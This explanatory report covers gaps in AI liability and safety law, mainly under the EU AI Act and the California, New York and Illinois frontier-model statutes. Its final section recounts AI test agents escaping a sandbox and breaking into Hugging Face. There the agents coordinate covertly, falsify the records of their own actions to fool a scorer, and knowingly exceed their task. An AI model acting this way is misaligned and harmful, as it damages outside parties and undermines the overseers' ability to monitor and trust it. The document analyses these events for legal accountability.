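# Gaps in the law on deploying advanced AI: who must keep it secure, and who answers for harm

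## What does it mean for the law to leave responsibility unassigned?

The European Union and several US states have laws on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much older law, such as that on negligence and fraud, also applies to these companies. These rules set out what a company must do to prevent harm and who answers for harm that happens anyway. In some situations they do neither, because the statute doesn't cover the event, it is unclear what the duty requires, or the way the harm came about fits none of the usual tests for liability.

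Legislators usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. In California, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

### From training to harm

Many companies can contribute to one AI system. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a healthcare provider that wants a tool for diagnosing disease.

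The tool starts with a developer, the company that trains the underlying model. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, the model weights, until the model does well on its training data. The weights are in effect the model itself, so anyone with a copy can run and alter it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses the term "provider" for the developer and for a company that commissions a model and markets it under its own name.

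The hospital hires a contractor instead of dealing with the developer directly. The contractor gets access to the model, trains it further on medical data and builds the surrounding software. The AI Act calls such a firm a "downstream provider". Another firm may collect and prepare the data. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the finished tool on patients. A developer can also be the deployer, as when it runs a public chatbot on a model it trained. The doctor who feeds in a scan and asks for a reading is the user. The person harmed is a patient whose tumour the tool misses. The patient has probably never heard of the developer and has no contract with it.

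The Law Commission thinks the hospital would probably owe this patient a duty of care, but is much less sure whether anyone else would. The firm that prepared the data is far removed from the patient, yet it may have strongly influenced how the tool behaves. The hospital could switch the tool off at any time but may have had little influence over its design.

The chain changes if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download the model and the developer cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put such open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

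The situation changes again if the hospital connects the model to other software and lets it order follow-up scans or write to patients by itself. The tool is then an AI agent, which breaks a goal into steps and carries them out without anyone approving each one. Agents can also hand work to other agents. In an interview for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving one task to an agent that spreads it over thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who or what decided anything. The results can surprise even the developer, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test.

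A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. Developers use their models for real work inside the company, sometimes well before release. In this internal deployment, the developer is also the deployer and the user, and the person harmed may have no connection to the company.

### Four senses of "responsible"

One could call almost anyone in the hospital's chain responsible for the missed tumour, and perhaps the tool as well, but "responsible" would not always mean the same thing. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to separate four senses of the word in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Karin Boxer examines the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*.

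The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position or a task. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. He said the winter storms were responsible, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense. Some people thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. Hart calls this capacity-responsibility, meaning that the man could understand and control what he was doing. It would be unfair to blame someone who lacked these capacities. Finally, the courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the lives and property lost, which is liability-responsibility. Hart also includes moral blame under liability, as a counterpart to legal liability.

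One man in the story is responsible in all four senses, but the senses did not all apply to the same person in a real case about failed brakes from the same year as Hart's book. Kathleen Maloney had stopped in a left-turn lane in California when Ramona Rath pulled in behind her. Rath pressed the brake pedal, but her brakes failed and she hit Maloney's car. A mechanic who overhauled the brakes three months earlier had installed a hydraulic hose badly, and it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have noticed the fault.

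The burst hose, the mechanic's work and Rath's driving were all causes of the crash. Rath had a role, since state law obliged her to keep her brakes in working order, and the mechanic had one too. Nobody suggested that Rath lacked the capacities of a normal adult, but she had not been careless, so she was not to blame. The California Supreme Court still held her liable for the mechanic's carelessness. Chief Justice Traynor (1968), in *Maloney v. Rath*, reasoned that the owner of a car can hire someone to maintain the brakes but cannot pass on the legal duty to maintain them with care. The court had practical reasons for making the owner pay, since the owner benefits from the car, chooses the mechanic, can demand repayment from the mechanic and can insure against the risk.

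With an AI system in the chain, there is something that acts but can carry only some of these responsibilities. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, apply Hart's scheme to such cases. They count as a cause anything that is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, and an AI system can easily meet that test. It can also have tasks. It cannot have legal duties or be liable, because no legal system recognises it as a person, and in their view it cannot be morally responsible either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Companies can have duties and can be liable. So when the hospital's tool takes over part of a doctor's work, the duties and liabilities attached to that work have to rest with some person or institution, and somebody has to decide which. (Whether moral blame can run out altogether is a separate dispute,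 which philosophers conduct under the name "responsibility gap".)

*What's my role?* (2024) notes that safety engineers already have names for the ways a responsibility attached to a role can fail, including "unassigned", "duplicated" and "not communicated". For example, a hospital may assume that its contractor is watching for errors after launch, while the contractor assumes that the hospital is.

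### Why "no AI law" never means "no law"

Statutes on frontier models are few and recent, but general law also applies to AI companies. It mostly governs conduct, whatever technology a person uses. A company that carelessly injures someone may have to pay under negligence law. Fraud law covers lies told for gain, computer-crime law covers unauthorised access to other people's machines, and consumer-protection law covers misleading claims about a product. None of these laws contains a general exemption for AI companies, so they apply even if the legislature has not mentioned AI.

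In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a detailed opinion on harms that nobody caused deliberately. The Taskforce found "no conceptual reason" why negligence should not apply to AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). It expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and it thinks developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use they could not have foreseen. The opinion does not bind any court. General law is still needed even under the AI Act, which regulates AI companies at length but does not address private-law liability. The Taskforce made this point when it opened its consultation, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for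 AI harms* (2026).

New York City's MyCity chatbot, a more everyday example, told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, and Farrar reports that journalists and watchdogs were unsure who was legally responsible for it. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues propose treating such a system much like a dog with a known owner. They consider it fairly harmless, and would require the agency or company behind it to correct its mistakes and compensate anyone they hurt. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports the English Taskforce's similar view that a business cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the falsehood.

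A victim can lose even when general law applies. A negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed a duty and broke it, and most crimes require a guilty state of mind (mens rea). Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness or intent, would avoid some of these difficulties, but in England it generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical product.

### Four kinds of gap

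People use "gap" to describe several different problems, which need different fixes. The categories below are original to this report, and the examples are invented.

A **coverage gap** exists when a law does not apply to the actor, the system or the event. Suppose a statute requires developers to report any incident in which a model causes a death. If a model empties ten thousand bank accounts and nobody dies, the developer does not have to report it under that statute. The bank's customers may still have a claim under general law, so any description of a gap should specify which law has it.

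In a **duty gap**, the law applies to the actor but sets no definite standard of conduct. For example, a statute might require "appropriate" security for model weights when no regulator or court has defined the word. One developer defends against ordinary criminals, while another spends far more to defend against foreign intelligence services. Both believe they comply, and it is hard to show that either is wrong.

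An **attribution gap** arises after harm has occurred, when nobody involved meets the tests for liability or blame. For example, a landlord tells an AI agent to cut the heating bill. The agent gets into the controls of the building next door and shuts off a shared boiler, and a tenant there falls ill. If the landlord, the software firm and the developer all took reasonable care, a negligence claim fails against each of them, and nobody had the intent that a crime would require. The Law Commission calls this a "liability gap" and thinks such cases are more likely with highly autonomous systems, though it does not claim that they must arise.

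In a **verification gap**, a duty exists but no outsider can tell whether the developer meets it. For example, the law might require a developer to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge before the developer's staff may use it. The developer could announce that it had done so but keep the results private, and no inspector would have a right to see them.

Closing one gap can expose another. If a regulator defines "appropriate" security, the duty gap closes, but without inspections a verification gap remains.

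### Gaps, choices and unenforced duties

Legislators sometimes leave a responsibility unassigned on purpose. California's main statute on frontier models, SB 53, is a well-documented example. The legislature passed an earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than that bill and as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. One draft collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law.

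Whether lawmakers left out an audit requirement by choice or by oversight, an outsider is no better able to check a developer's conduct, but the reason affects how hard the gap is to close. Correcting an oversight may take only an amendment that few people oppose, whereas reversing a choice means reopening an argument that one side has already lost. Courts also leave gaps by choice. In *Maloney v. Rath*, the judges considered strict liability for failed brakes and declined to impose it because they thought only the legislature could write the detailed rules it would need.

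Vetoes, deleted clauses and express exceptions are decent evidence that a gap is deliberate. For example, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some cases are hard to classify, because a legislature may draw a line knowingly and technology may then move past it. California's lawmakers seem to have expected this, since they require the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year, starting no later than January 1, 2027.

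One can also find a real gap and decide to accept it. The Law Commission points out that people and companies already cause plenty of harm without being liable for it. When AI causes harm and no one is liable, the Commission would ask whether that defeats the purposes of imposing liability.

Failing to enforce a law is also different from leaving responsibility unassigned. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from those that do not comply. If a developer published no framework and the Attorney General took no action, the law would still have assigned the responsibility. The remedy would be a lawsuit, or perhaps more funding for enforcement.

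Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether developers are obeying a law or the state is not enforcing it. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, but exempts those reports from the state's public-records law. A year without penalties might therefore mean that every developer reported what it should have, or that some did not and nobody pursued them.

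## What do the laws now in force require of companies that build and deploy frontier models?

As of early December 2026, two statutes on frontier models are in force: the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have enacted laws modelled on California's, but both take effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's law don't begin until 2028. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models. Nearly all the duties in these laws fall on developers. The hospital in the earlier example, which uses a diagnostic tool on its patients, has no duties under the three state laws, and the AI Act's main rules for such tools do not apply yet.

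### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products that companies build with them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks competently, and other firms can build it into their own systems. Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give firms that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

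Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced capabilities to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and it can argue that its model does not pose such risks. The Commission can also apply the systemic-risk label to a model trained with fewer operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules for models but would not count as a frontier model in California.

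Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by having testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also report serious incidents, keep the model adequately secure, and assess and mitigate its risks. These risks include harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough or how much risk may remain after mitigation.

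Much of the missing detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025, after independent experts had drafted it in consultation with companies and civil society. Its safety chapter commits a developer to write a framework for managing systemic risks, to define in advance which risks it would not accept, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. A developer that signs can point to the code as evidence that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to show by other means that it meets the same duties. (A separate code, with more than 180 signatories, deals with the labelling of AI-generated content.)

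The model rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures, impose fines and require providers to take models off the market, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

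The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). How much it can do with its new powers is less certain. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Gao reports. The Office can also learn of problems through complaints from the public and from firms that build on a model, and people who work with AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel.

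The Act regulates deployers mainly through its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These rules require deployers, among other things, to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. Systems inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. The hospital's diagnostic tool would probably fall in this group.

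Some transparency duties already apply to deployers. In Gao's example, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions and choose advertisements for them must put up a notice saying so. Companies must also disclose deepfakes, and providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine.

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it still covers the civilian use of a system sold to both an army and hospitals. It also does not apply to systems and models developed solely for scientific research, or to the pre-market work already mentioned.

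### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI laws, shows that its duties depend on the size of both the developer and the model. Any company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The threshold of 10^26 operations counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the demanding duties apply only to this group. A well-funded start-up could train an extremely capable model and still fall outside this group because its revenues were too low.

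The statute addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

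Many serious harms do not meet this test. If a model helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal $2 million each, the total could exceed $1 billion without any single incident coming close. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity and from information already publicly available in much the same form.

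A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

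All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although there is a defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

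The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The rules do not cover reports to journalists. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer who discovers a danger but has no safety role must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

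Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which goes up to $1 million per violation. A single penalty is at most 0.2% of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue, though the statute does not define how to count violations, and penalties for several failures might add up. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

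### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. In an accompanying memorandum, she objected that the Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one that is close to California's law and does not include the prohibition.

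The amended act still goes beyond SB 53 in some respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can issue rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. Unlike SB 53, the act has no section protecting whistleblowers.

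New York will also require large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The act lists the information the statement must contain, which covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people. A developer does not have to show that its model is safe, and the act does not provide for refusing a registration on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size.

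Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. It gives the auditor access to unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

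*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audit is meant only to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could truthfully certify that a developer had kept every promise in a weak framework. Illinois will therefore partly close a verification gap but leave the duty gap open.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
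|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Training computation | Over 10^25 operations for presumed systemic risk | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission | None | Every two years | Every year |
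| Outside check | Commission can evaluate models | None required | None required | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws work as a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the large developers operate in all three states, while Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". For the core duties, Davis Wright Tremaine's description seems more accurate, since the laws define a frontier model and catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The laws differ mostly in deadlines, registration and audits, and a developer can comply with all three by following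 the strictest version of each requirement.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and members have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision against such laws from a larger bill, and House Republicans later considered putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill but backed off, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or put pressure on the states in other ways.

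The most substantial attempt at a federal framework so far is the Great American AI Act, a bill that would combine federal safety rules for frontier models with a broad override of state AI laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks it is the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but he argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the override would make the bill do more harm than good unless Congress rewrites it. Congress has not passed the bill, and the state laws remain in force.

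California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's, and a developer that follows that rule then meets the state's reporting duty. New York's law and the Illinois bill have a similar clause.

### Companies write the rules

The three state laws require each company to write and publish its own standard, which it is then legally bound to follow. In most safety regulation, the state sets the standard. Suppose one developer promises that outside biologists will test every new model for six weeks before release, and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both release a model without testing it, the first has broken the law, but the second may well not have.

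The EU's rules are partly similar, because developers that sign the Code of Practice also write their own frameworks. But Article 55 also requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, whatever their frameworks say. If a developer fully complies with a weak framework, the Commission can still find that it breached this duty and order it to do more. California's Attorney General has no such power under SB 53, and can only check whether the developer published what it had to, told the truth and followed its own framework.

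There is a serious case for letting companies write the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. Companies also hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 therefore lets them choose their methods and requires them to publish information that can guide later laws. The report gives examples of risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed but materialized within a year. Models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and got into outside databases without permission, so a detailed list of required tests from 2025 might already be out of date.

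The design also makes voluntary promises enforceable. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, but not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A company that ignores its framework can now face a penalty. Before the statute, it risked little more than embarrassment, or perhaps a claim that it had misled consumers.

Critics reply that disclosure cannot replace a standard of care, meaning a level of caution that the law requires regardless of what the company has promised. A developer that honestly discloses a large risk and then takes it may have complied fully with SB 53. The law can even reward vague promises, since precise ones are easier to break. A developer can also weaken an inconvenient framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. California's legislators seem to have seen the problem, because their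 findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law's operative sections do not require developers to take such care.

SB 53 itself also gives the state few ways to verify what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of risk assessments, but it has no right under the statute to test a model or inspect a company. Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but call SB 53 a first step, and they accept that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and more information about serious incidents.

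Negligence law already imposes a duty of care, which is one answer to the critics. SB 53 leaves this and all other legal duties intact, and its disclosure requirements could help victims, whose lawyers could use a developer's published framework as evidence of what it knew and which precautions it considered sensible. But people normally can't sue for negligence until someone has been hurt, so negligence law is a poor fit for the events SB 53 addresses, which could kill more than 50 people.

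### The duty of care that California rejected

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely, and the Attorney General could have sued over an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was harmed. Developers would still have written their own safety protocols, but a court could have ruled on whether those protocols were good enough.

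The drawback is that nobody knew, and largely nobody knows now, what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Courts usually work this out from an industry's customs and earlier cases, but the customs were new and there were no earlier cases. Newsom's objection was different. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, has the same computation threshold as SB 1047 and differs mainly in what it requires of developers. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

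Newsom has since moved back towards the vetoed bill. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, he ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, an idea from SB 1047, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The main recommendation, published on November 18, is that the state, instead of the companies, should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

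California has enacted two smaller laws that could support such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations are not law. The legislature would have to adopt them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

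## Why did California's AI safety law not cover the first break-ins by AI agents?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the break-in itself, and a state official later told legislators that the law had not required a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require death, injury or damage on an enormous scale, and nobody has reported any of these at Hugging Face. The fourth concerns models that deceive their developer, and the state's conclusion is easier to dispute on that point.

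### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full abilities, according to its technical report on the incident. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

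OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents did. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. From July 8, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

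The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in one of OpenAI's internal services. They then used flaws in Hugging Face's systems together with login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. California's attorney general says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

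Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early reports had assumed they wanted the answers to the test. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they had concluded that the scorer would also check how they got them and fail anyone who had cheated. As far as the investigators know, it had no such check. The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

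According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network, and on July 20 it matched credentials found in its investigation to those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on July 21.

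OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. An alert on June 27 led staff to agents using an internal service to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, which it later traced to its agents. It took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The main attack began to develop the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these warnings.

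Most of what is known about how well OpenAI handled the warnings still comes from OpenAI itself. The outside researchers spent six days on its premises and took no payment beyond free use of its models for their experiments. But OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, and they agreed not to examine its safeguards, the extent of the security failure or the quality of its response.

### Other break-ins

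The Hugging Face case was the largest of several. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed cases of their systems getting into other organisations' production systems without permission. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. KQED describes an unreleased OpenAI model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving at the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

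In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a government data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of the breach until September. Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

SB 53 would have been a poor way to inform Australia even if the breach had met its definition. A developer sends its report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. The statute does not require anyone to tell the victim, and it does not list foreign governments among the recipients.

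### Applying California's definition

The first category of incident in the text that AGORA reproduces is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". OpenAI's agents stole credentials, data and code from Hugging Face, but there is no report that they took or altered a frontier model's weights. Even if they had, the law would have required a report in this category only once someone was killed or injured as a result, however capable the model.

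Legislators added this condition late. Winshell found that the July 2025 draft covered theft or modification of weights that could lead to safety risks, and that an edit on September 5 limited this to cases of injury or death. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, lists the narrowing of some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm" among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators therefore chose to leave this part of the gap, though they may not have foreseen how soon it would matter.

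The statute also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The break-in closely fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But it doesn't qualify, because the known losses at Hugging Face are far below the statute's minimum.

Another category is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but a developer has presumably lost control of its agents if they attack another company for days without the developer's knowledge. However, nobody was injured, and stolen data and damage to a business do not count under this category, however large the loss.

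The last category does not require injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Only this category excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour it refers to is deceiving the developer. A test that tempts a model to lie to its overseers would qualify for the exclusion, but it is doubtful that ExploitGym does, because it was designed to elicit hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it treats it as covering the test that OpenAI was running, as does Mission Local when it describes reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation.

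OpenAI's better defence is that the agents were mostly trying to fool a machine. They worked a good deal on falsifying the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found at least one successful falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) describes these as small, easily noticed trials and adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The falsification was aimed at the scorer, but a scorer in OpenAI's testing system could arguably be one of the developer's "controls". The statute does not specify whether deception has to target a person.

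Whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk would also be disputed. OpenAI's own report makes such an increase hard to deny, because it calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a "critical shift" in the security landscape.

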